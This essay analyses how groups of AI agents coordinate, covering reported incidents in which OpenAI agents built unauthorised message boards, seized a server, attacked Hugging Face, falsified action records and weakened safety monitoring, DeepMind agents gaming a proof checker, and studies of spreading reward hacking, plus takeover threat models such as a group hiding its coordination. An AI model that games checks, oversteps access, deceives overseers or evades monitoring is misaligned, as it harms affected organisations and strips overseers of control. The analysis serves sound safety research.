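OpenAI traces the message boards to training its models to work together. It believes the models generalised from using the official messaging tool and began to look for collaborators even without it. During training, agents occasionally left notes on shared systems, and other agents found and answered them. Training then reinforced the practice. The research model behind most of the attack had also been trained to be persistent and good at collaborating.

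To check this explanation, OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same throughout the run, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, became much more common. This supports the explanation only in part, because if training had simply rewarded agents for contacting each other, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may instead have taught them to make better use of a habit they already had.

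The same report gives a rival explanation. Training sometimes rewarded agents for using their surroundings in unintended ways, and this behaviour increased during the run. An agent with that habit might treat other agents as another resource. This would explain why the agents asked each other for help, but not why some gave so much of it.

A better test would be to train two models the same way but give only one of them the messaging tool, then compare how often each model's agents contacted each other without permission. OpenAI reports no such comparison. METR did not test the explanation either, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside its agreed scope.

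The habit seems to be part of the model itself. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, before the agents in the attack had started, and new agents built another within two days of the restart. The habit also appeared outside hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were only supposed to retrieve information from the web. But METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents too, so the cause may not be specific to OpenAI.

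### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

Even copies of one model that share a message board do not always cooperate. In the September 2026 paper *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements in a language that a computer can check. A forum post of the same name by skybrian quotes the paper at length.

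All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, they had the same core instructions but different mathematical personas, and the researchers cast them as peers at a scientific conference. They had a public message board, private messages, and a library that automatically published every solution the checking program accepted. The researchers told them to collaborate and warned that any agent that tried to get around the checks would receive no credit.

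The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the first run. In 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them got stuck and found a flaw in the checking program that let it pass off trivial statements as hard ones. After the library published this agent's fake proofs, other agents studied and copied them, and 27 minutes later the last 34 problems were marked as solved.

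The agents reacted in four ways:

- Nine cheated and showed no scruples about the rules.
- Five refused at first and then cheated. One of these saw that others were going unpunished and concluded that the warning was "a bluff".
- Twenty-four refused to cheat and objected. They inspected the library, warned others, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checking program. One announced in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until the organisers had restored integrity.
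- Sixty-two never noticed. They kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

The protests changed nothing because nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the agents had no power to delete fake proofs or punish cheats. Paglieri and colleagues blame the design of the institution rather than a lack of norms among the agents. According to both news reports, the same division appeared in independent runs, so one unusual agent probably didn't cause it.

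Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 (63%) resisted it. On OpenAI's message board, there was almost no resistance to the attack. According to tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their open channels, where honest agents could see the fraud, and earlier cases in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few dissented.

Openness may have helped, but the agents on OpenAI's board could also see what the others were doing. Other differences could matter as much. The two groups ran on different models, and OpenAI's agents mostly found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, whereas DeepMind gave all 100 agents access from the start. In DeepMind's experiment, each problem also closed once an agent had an accepted solution, so every cheat took credit away from honest agents. A cheat that worked on ExploitGym would not have hurt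 the other agents and might have helped them all. DeepMind could test the effect of rivalry by letting any number of agents earn credit for the same problem. If far fewer agents then objected, rivalry would explain part of the resistance.

### How unified were the two groups?

Nobody ran the four tests of unity on either group, but the records contain rough substitutes for them.

OpenAI's agents did reasonably well on the test of consistency. They shared an aim and beliefs about the scorer, though some of this was probably only correlated behaviour, and they usually recognised each other's claims and vetoes. DeepMind's agents did badly because, after the cheat appeared, some faked proofs, some exposed the fakes, and most kept doing mathematics.

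Another test is whether the goal survives when members are replaced. The founder of OpenAI's board passed its notes to a successor, which continued the work and greatly expanded it. When the organisers of the attack stopped on 12 July, the attack faded, but so many ordinary members stopped with them that we cannot tell which loss mattered more. The remaining members returned to an older project under another organiser.

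This is weaker evidence of a group goal than it seems, because most newcomers to the board arrived already wanting to pass a task that they could not complete honestly. A queue outside a bakery also keeps its goal after every customer in it has been replaced, because each new customer arrives wanting bread. The newcomers did clearly get their methods from the group. METR found that agents which rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted the practice of signing messages, which an earlier wave of agents had started.

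DeepMind did not replace any agents during its experiment. The library kept the fake proofs, so the method could have lasted even if the agent that invented it had been replaced. Similar results in other runs show that Gemini agents tend to divide in this way, but they don't show that any group of agents held on to a goal.

The evidence on conflict within the groups is more informative. OpenAI's agents could persuade a reluctant member to give up its remaining budget, and an owner could often stop others from interfering with its work. But they relied mostly on requests and moral pressure, and nothing stopped an agent from ignoring a hold or withdrawing from an experiment. In DeepMind's group, nobody settled the conflict. The honest agents could describe the rules they wanted but could not enforce them, and the cheats won because they were faster.

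The hardest test for a group to meet is pursuing a goal that none of its members was given. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to a goal each of them had been given, which was to pass its task, although nobody told them to attack and their instructions ruled out any method except the intended one. When the main organiser found no sign that Hugging Face's systems could help with passing, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The best candidate for a goal of the group's own is gaining resources for the collective. METR's assistants found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details in 66 of the 100 agents whose motives they examined. That interest might have become independent of the tasks, but more access also gave each agent more ways to pass its own task.

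The DeepMind agents that cheated were also trying to complete their assigned problems. Nobody had asked the honest agents to investigate or protest, but the rule they were defending was in their own instructions.

### One agent, an organisation or a crowd?

Neither group was one agent. We can predict what OpenAI's agents did just by assuming that each wanted to pass its task and was somewhat inclined to help the others. We would not expect the parts of a single agent with a single goal to overwrite each other's work or back out of experiments to protect their own scores, as these agents did. The single-agent description works best for a few hours on 11 July, when nearly all of them turned to the attack, but even then each had its own reason to join.

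From 9 July until the mass shutdown, the board is best described as a loose organisation. It had specialists, owners, organisers and a record of what it had learned, and it ran experiments that no member could have completed alone. It also meets the undemanding conditions for a group agent, because its messages recorded shared beliefs and its members acted on them in pursuit of a common aim. But if the members already had that aim, calling the board a group agent adds little to our predictions. OpenAI's term "automated agent collective" is accurate if it means no more than this.

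The board was closer to a crowd with a shared aim before 9 July, and again after most of the organisers had left. The same is true of many agents that joined the attack without an assignment. DeepMind's agents were a crowd with a shared aim only for the first hour, when they were all trying to prove theorems. After that, the cheats and their opponents formed two small crowds with opposite aims, and most agents belonged to neither. The cheats hardly needed to coordinate, because any one of them could have faked all the remaining proofs alone, given time.

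OpenAI's agents quickly began helping each other, which is some evidence that copies of one model will act as one agent. DeepMind's experiment is a strong counterexample, since 100 copies with the same core instructions ended up on opposite sides within an hour and a half. But a loose organisation of agents was still able to enter Hugging Face's systems in about three days without having a single will.

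## How a gradual rise in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack did not need all of them. If a plan needed all 700, any one agent could ruin it by backing out, misreading its assignment or alerting a human. If each agent independently does its part with probability *p*, the plan succeeds with probability *p*⁷⁰⁰. That is 0.09% if *p* is 0.99, 50% if it is 0.999, and 93% if it is 0.9999. Someone who watched a single agent would barely notice the improvement, but the group would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

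So even if Barnett may be right that the ability to coordinate rises in small steps, the behaviour of groups of AI systems could still change suddenly. This could happen because reliability compounds, because agents follow a majority, or because they copy what they see others do.

### Reliability that compounds

The table shows how often a plan succeeds if it needs every member of the group.

| Reliability of each agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 700 agents |
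|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.09% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

As agents become more reliable, small groups succeed long before large ones. An overseer who found that groups of ten succeed 90% of the time could work out that each agent is about 99% reliable, and that groups of 700 would become dangerous if each agent failed a tenth as often.

The faster the failure rate falls, the more sudden the change. For the plan's chance of success to rise from 10% to 90%, each agent's failure rate has to fall from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 6,600, which takes four and a half halvings. People would have more than four years to watch this happen if the rate halved every year, but less than five months if it halved every month. A single new tool could also cause much of the rise at once. For example, a checking program that caught nine in ten lapses would raise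 each agent's reliability from 0.99 to 0.999, and the plan's chance of success from 0.09% to 50%.

Most real plans tolerate some failures. If a plan needs any 630 of the 700 agents, it succeeds about 6% of the time when *p* is 0.88, 52% when it is 0.90 and 98% when it is 0.92. Far less reliable agents can therefore carry it out. This tolerance makes the change more gradual in percentage points, because the chance of success now rises from 10% to 90% over about three points of reliability instead of 0.3. But if the agents' failure rate halved every year, that rise would take only about five months. In a large group of independent agents, nearly the same share complies every time, so a slight increase in that share can take the plan from almost always failing to almost always working.

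Correlation between the agents flattens the curve. If all 700 always made the same choice, the plan would succeed with probability *p*, or 99% at a reliability of 0.99. In a less extreme case, 80% of the agents comply in half of all situations and 95% in the other half. The plan that needs 630 would then work about half the time, and raising both figures by one percentage point would make little difference. Independent agents with the same average reliability would succeed only about 3% of the time.

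Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so *p*⁷⁰⁰ probably understates how often a group of copies would succeed at a plan that needs all of them. The formula is a better guide for systems with different designs and owners, and for plans such as cover-ups, which fail if even one member is honest.

### Agreement without an organiser

In August 2026, Öz reported in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that large groups of agents could settle on one of two meaningless options without a leader or an instruction to agree. The article was based on *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. An earlier version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

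The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. At the start, half the agents supported an option called "k" and half supported "z". A program then picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asked it to choose an option. The agents had no memory of earlier choices and no reward for agreeing. Each agent chose about ten times on average.

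With 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Agreement also depended on group size. When a group of 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, the researchers separated the two camps and let each try again. The camps kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

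De Marzo and colleagues estimated a *critical group size* for each model, beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of reaching its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so each extra point multiplied the size by about the same factor. But this trend is based on a handful of models, all now more than two years old.

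Nearly all the models followed the same formula. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports the first. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, agents choose at random. If all the agents choose by this formula, the next value of *m* is tanh(β*m*) on average, so the group settles where

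*m* = tanh(β*m*)

Suppose that 60% of the agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.8, *m* falls to 0.16, then to 0.13, and eventually to zero. If β is 1.5, *m* rises to 0.29, then to 0.41, and settles at about 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side. No common choice can form when β is below 1, but at β = 1.1, *m* settles at about 0.5, a majority of three to one. A small increase in each agent's tendency to follow the others can therefore turn a group that stays evenly split into one with a clear majority. Physicists use the same equation to describe how iron becomes magnetic as it cools.

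Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, β. Even when everyone else supports one option, an agent chooses the other with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents will therefore have about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The threshold rises with group size because every agent has to conform at the same moment, which is the problem of compounding reliability again. Above the threshold, even a large group reaches complete agreement quickly. Below it, the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the group, so in practice a large group never agrees completely.

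### Why large groups fail to agree

For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. The 2024 version attributes this decline to the social character of the question, and reports that the models had no comparable trouble with simple counting tasks. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues instead that some models merely have trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list. When he added the totals for each option to GPT-4o's instructions, its majority force stopped weakening and the critical size disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the totals.

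Another of Itkin's tests complicates his explanation. When he asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list grew. This suggests that the model could find the majority but did not always do so before choosing. Whichever explanation is right, a single line of text removed the limit for GPT-4o. A group's ability to agree could therefore jump if somebody redesigned its message board, even with no change in the model.

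Itkin's claim that some models have no critical size also depends on his definition. He requires only that β stay above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for complete agreement. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, which would allow complete agreement only in groups of up to about 45 agents. In a larger group, about 97% of the agents would still end up on the same side, which is enough only if the group can act without the rest.

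AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the limit of 1,000 with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. The comparison is poor because the agents had no relationships to maintain. They saw a complete list of everyone's choices, and people given such a list might also agree in large numbers. De Marzo was more cautious, telling Öz that the agents had one basic ingredient of coordination, but that the study did not show they could cooperate on complicated jobs.

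### Minorities that tip a group

Agents can settle on a convention without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent knew only about its own recent encounters, but the groups converged on one name, and a committed minority could later make them switch to another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) also says that groups of tens of agents can develop social conventions.

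The options in those experiments were arbitrary. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opinions on which models often have a preference, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They tested nine models and added a second number, *h*, for the model's bias towards one opinion:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

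If the bias is strong, the group always ends up with the opinion the model is biased towards. If the bias is weak and the majority force is strong, the group can get stuck on the other opinion. For example, agents running on Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. But when 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group kept it. In the theory, when β is 2, a group can get stuck in this way if *h* is below about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the corresponding condition for Gemma, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

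The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 35 of them changed the opinion of a group of 50 ordinary agents, which kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

The theory shows that a sudden change may come with little warning. Suppose that β is 2, the agents have no bias, and 98% of them support one option. Stubborn agents who support the other option then join one at a time. When there are 19 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones, about 82% of the ordinary agents still support the original option. One or two more per 100 make almost all of them switch. Removing the stubborn agents doesn't reverse the change, because the ordinary agents now see a majority for the new option. A group's state can therefore depend on its history even if its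 members have no memory.

Across the models and opinions, the tipping points the researchers observed clustered around those their formula predicted. But the researchers call these shifts "misalignment", which is a strong word for a group stating an opinion its members would not otherwise have chosen. The agents had to name one of two opinions without explaining their choice, and their answers had no consequences. An agent that goes along with the majority in such a game might still refuse to join it in a harmful act.

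### Conduct that spreads

Programming tests provide better evidence about actions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed this test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

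With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
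| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting figure probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated after reading this sentence alone. Most of the effect of other agents' conduct came from the first example, so one success could completely change a team's behaviour.

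An agent that sees a cheat marked as accepted learns both that the cheat is allowed and how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid changed only the label. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted, so permission matters. But they also copied rejected cheats, which still showed them how to cheat. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. These results may help explain why cheating spread so quickly in DeepMind's experiment, where the library published every fake proof as an accepted solution.

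Contagion also has a threshold. Suppose each case of cheating leads to *R* new cases on average. If *R* is 0.5, one case leads to an average total of two, including itself. If *R* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *R* is above 1, cheating can keep spreading until few agents are left to copy it. A small change in how often agents copy each other, or in how many of them see each case, can therefore turn a few isolated cases into widespread cheating.

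Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads through networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the remaining agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

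Some of this cheating was not contagion. The planted cheat had six neighbours, about 3% of the agents Vaid measured, so most of the 11% had probably not seen its work. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. They may have inferred from the failures that honest work would not pass. The later rise to 30% was also fairly steady, so the sharpest change was in how individual agents responded to an accepted cheat, not in how cheating spread through the network.

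### Which agents copy

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much weaker effect. They gave similar tasks to 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. The overall rate of cheating was 66.2% in these teams, compared with 62.9% in teams whose fourth member said nothing. When the fourth member said it had reported the problem honestly, the rate was 55.7%.

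The models behind these averages differed widely. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time if the fourth member was silent, 98.3% if it had cheated and 45% if it had been honest. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, and submitted their work without reading the message. The two Claude models never cheated, though most of their agents read the message. Claude Opus 5.5 also resisted in Vaid's experiments, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So peers mainly influence agents that could either cheat or act honestly.

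The experiments also differed in what the agents saw. Vaid's agents could read a working program, while Ozer and colleagues' agents saw only a claim in a chat. Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that cheating spread between the three unscripted agents either, but only 60 of their 1,260 agents posted anything, so there was little to copy.

A smaller test by the security company Check Point also suggests that teammates' behaviour influences an agent more than their arguments do. In Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, an agent opened a forbidden folder in 44% of runs when none of its scripted teammates changed their position on the rule, and in 98% when eight of them did. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the rate fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. The test used one model and a scenario the company had adjusted so that the agent would start out undecided.

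Mixing models could therefore stop an epidemic of cheating. If six agents see each cheat and 44% of them copy it, *R* is about 2.6. If 70% of the agents ran on a model that never copied cheats, *R* would fall to about 0.8 and the cheating would die out. This estimate is rough, since some of Vaid's 44% had several cheating neighbours or would have cheated anyway. But it supports Drexler's view that variety makes collusion harder, provided the models differ in how they respond to their peers.

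Timely warnings also helped. When an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of the agents that saw an unlabelled cheat copied it. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers have had a similar argument about single language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, where small models do no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

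Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*⁵, which is 3% when *p* is 0.5 and 59% when it is 0.9. The share of correct digits rises steadily from 50% to 90%, so anyone who measured it could have seen the improvement coming. But a customer who needs the exact sum can't use an answer with four correct digits, so for that customer the model goes from nearly useless to fairly useful.

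The jump in a plan that needs all 700 agents is of this kind. It disappears if we measure each agent's reliability instead of the plan's success, but the people the plan harms would care whether it succeeds. So the choice of measure matters mainly for warning. An overseer could follow the trend by counting individual lapses, but would see nothing until late if they counted only completed conspiracies.

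The choice of measure can't explain tipping. If a change looked sudden only because of how we measured it, undoing the cause would undo the effect. In the experiments with stubborn agents, two groups with the same members and the same outside pressure could hold opposite opinions because they had different histories, and this difference would remain however we scored the opinions. The start of a majority at β = 1 is an intermediate case, because the majority grows continuously from zero, but very steeply. In a group of 50, chance variation blurs even this threshold.

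Cheating can spread when agents copy one another. If each case leads on average to just over one more (*R* just above 1), the outbreak may still reach only a small share of a large group. But each new case gives other agents another example to copy, so a local failure can spread through the group before anyone has corrected the first case.

### What can be predicted

Developers could estimate all three thresholds without building a dangerous group. For plans that need many agents, they could count lapses in small teams and check whether agents tend to lapse at the same time. This works only if the agents behave the same way in tests as they would in real use. A developer would also need about 30,000 trials without a lapse to be 95% confident that an agent lapses less than once in 10,000 trials.

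For consensus, a developer can measure β by showing one agent lists with different majorities, then calculate what a group would do. Itkin asks a model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, then simulates large groups on a laptop. For contagion, the developer has to know how many agents see each violation and how many copy it. Vaid recommends letting agents see their peers' graded work during safety tests, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

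Such predictions hold only while the conditions stay the same. Giving GPT-4o the totals removed its limit on group size, and telling Luna agents how the system accepted work made many of them cheat. A developer who had measured either model before the change would have badly mispredicted its behaviour afterwards. Even a developer who knew the correct threshold could not predict when groups of agents would reach it, because nobody has measured how fast they are improving.

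We also can't learn from the consensus experiments whether a group will come to share a goal. Nearly all the drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road, and newcomers quickly do the same, but the drivers are still going to different places. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

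## Whether rising coordination would be noticed and reversed

Nobody can yet say when groups of AI agents will be able to act together against people, so it matters a lot whether people would notice that ability developing. Barnett expects people to notice the harms of growing coordination before these become extreme, and to pull back if the drawbacks seem too great. OpenAI's experience in 2026 tests both predictions. Its agents had been leaving each other messages for about ten weeks before the company understood what was happening, and it has since had several months to respond.

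### How much warning people would get

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith asks when people will first have to rely on AI systems choosing not to take control, because the systems would succeed if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind of advantage | When AI systems have it |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from any other |
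| Coordination | A set of systems could take over by working together, and they are able to work together |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of systems all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose control if a set of systems all sought power over a long period, even without coordinating |

A unilateral advantage should be the easiest to notice in advance, because developers can test one system and compare its abilities with the defences around it. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system.

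But that defence would probably include other AI systems, since it may take a very capable AI to catch a very capable hacker. The defenders could then have a coordination advantage over the people who rely on them. Suppose a hundred AI systems guard a country's banks and power stations, any sixty of them could take control together, and none can contact the others. Each system might pass every test people gave it individually. If somebody connected them all to one messaging service, the systems could gain a coordination advantage overnight, even though none of them had changed. To get any warning, people would have to watch the connections between the systems as well as each system.

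Cutting those connections would not remove a short-term correlation advantage, because that advantage does not depend on the systems exchanging messages. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many systems at once. One system's visible attempt could have the same effect, if the others hoped to share in its success or feared what people would do after it failed. Overseers might get some warning by testing how a widely used model behaves in such a crisis, since its copies would probably react alike.

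People would have more time to respond if the systems acted months apart. If one system escaped in January and another in July, people would have six months to deal with the first before the second. They could still waste that time by treating each escape as an isolated fault and not fixing its cause.

### Why a group might hide what it can do

People sometimes get difficult things right on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, because they have learned enough from safer attempts beforehand. Carlsmith particularly worries that AI systems might work against this learning by hiding their motives while the stakes are low. A group of AI systems could likewise hide its ability to coordinate.

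Suppose a group of AI systems wants control, and an attempt today would have a 5% chance of success. If it failed, people would retrain or delete the systems. If the systems expect their chance to reach 60% in a year, and think there is a 20% chance that people will replace them before then, they would put their overall chance of success from waiting at 48% (0.8 × 0.6). In the meantime, they would want to hide how well they work together, because people who knew might separate them.

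A group of agents would find it difficult to keep hiding its ability to coordinate. If there were a thousand occasions on which an agent might give the group away, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the group would have only a 37% chance of keeping its secret. Developers also replace their models every few months, so waiting makes sense only if the next models share the group's goal. And if agents did badly at joint work in training, developers would train them until they did better. But that training wouldn't expose an ability to collude against overseers, because developers don't score agents on it.

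The argument also holds only if agents care about something beyond their current task. Most of OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test within days and had little to gain from looking harmless for months. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though the falsifications METR found were small and obvious. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. They discussed this openly in private reasoning that people could read, so they apparently weren't trying to deceive people.

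### What OpenAI's staff saw

According to OpenAI, the first message appeared on 12 May 2026. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a shared server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to leave their own. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board, and also saw agents going online without permission.

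On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. The staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the server offline, closed the gaps they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, new agents set up another channel, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

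Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after another alert, and on 20 July it realised that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

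Signs of trouble had therefore reached OpenAI's staff three times before the attack, and twice they saw the message board itself. But different people had different information. One team knew about the board in May and the on-call staff learned of it in June, yet in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

The signs were also easy to misread because the agents had been told to attack software, and an attack could look like the test working as planned. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, claims the company made this mistake in June. When the server failed in July, the staff treated the failure as a security fault and repaired the server, but the repairs did not address the agents' habit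 of looking for each other.

OpenAI admits that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had also focused on internal coding rather than research tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it designed that monitoring after it knew what to look for, and an extra alert would have helped only if staff had taken it more seriously than the one on 27 June.

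This is awkward for Barnett, who expects people to see where a trend is heading. OpenAI's staff saw agents coordinating eight weeks before the company understood how far this had gone. The possibility was not new to the industry either. The month the first notes appeared, METR published a report, based partly on information from OpenAI, on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

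People outside the company had even less chance to notice. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but made only 27 public. An incident is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the claim. But governments and rival developers can't respond to a trend if only one company can see it.

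### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. By 23 July it had stopped its work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, though six days later it found and shut down another version still in use. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its newer models for two weeks. Late that month, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was still holding back some work, including the release of its Astra model.

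OpenAI also announced that automatic monitors now check agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests of its most advanced models. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is making unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an incident, and is expanding its multi-agent training to make agents harder to manipulate through unverified channels.

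These changes were tested on 20 September, when an agent escaped from its restricted environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI had become far better at noticing such behaviour but was still slow to stop it. That delay could matter, because in July more than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of the first note. However, the comparison with the spring is imperfect, because it is easier to recognise one agent contacting a chatbot than to foresee what scattered notes between agents will lead to.

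On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and block internet access. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The lawsuit criticises the pause for lasting only about five days. Whether OpenAI dealt with the cause matters more than the pause's length, and most of the work it described was on containment. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar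 incidents as agents become more capable.

In October, OpenAI said that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them had denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A day later, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

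It is hard to tell from OpenAI's disclosures whether its agents' behaviour is getting worse. The company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such a review would turn up more incidents even if the agents were now behaving better. OpenAI has also become more open, publishing six incident reports in September, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

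### Why large teams keep growing

OpenAI has restricted what its agents can reach, but it has not stopped training them to work together. Its technical report describes communication between agents as a useful way to work quickly, which is risky in some circumstances but not inherently a problem. In September, the company said it had run 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, about eight times as many as had used the July message board.

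People who investigate agents now depend on large teams of them too. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, much of it to run agents that managed large groups of other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI. The agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. Carlsmith thinks this kind of dependence on AI makes a coordination advantage hard to avoid.

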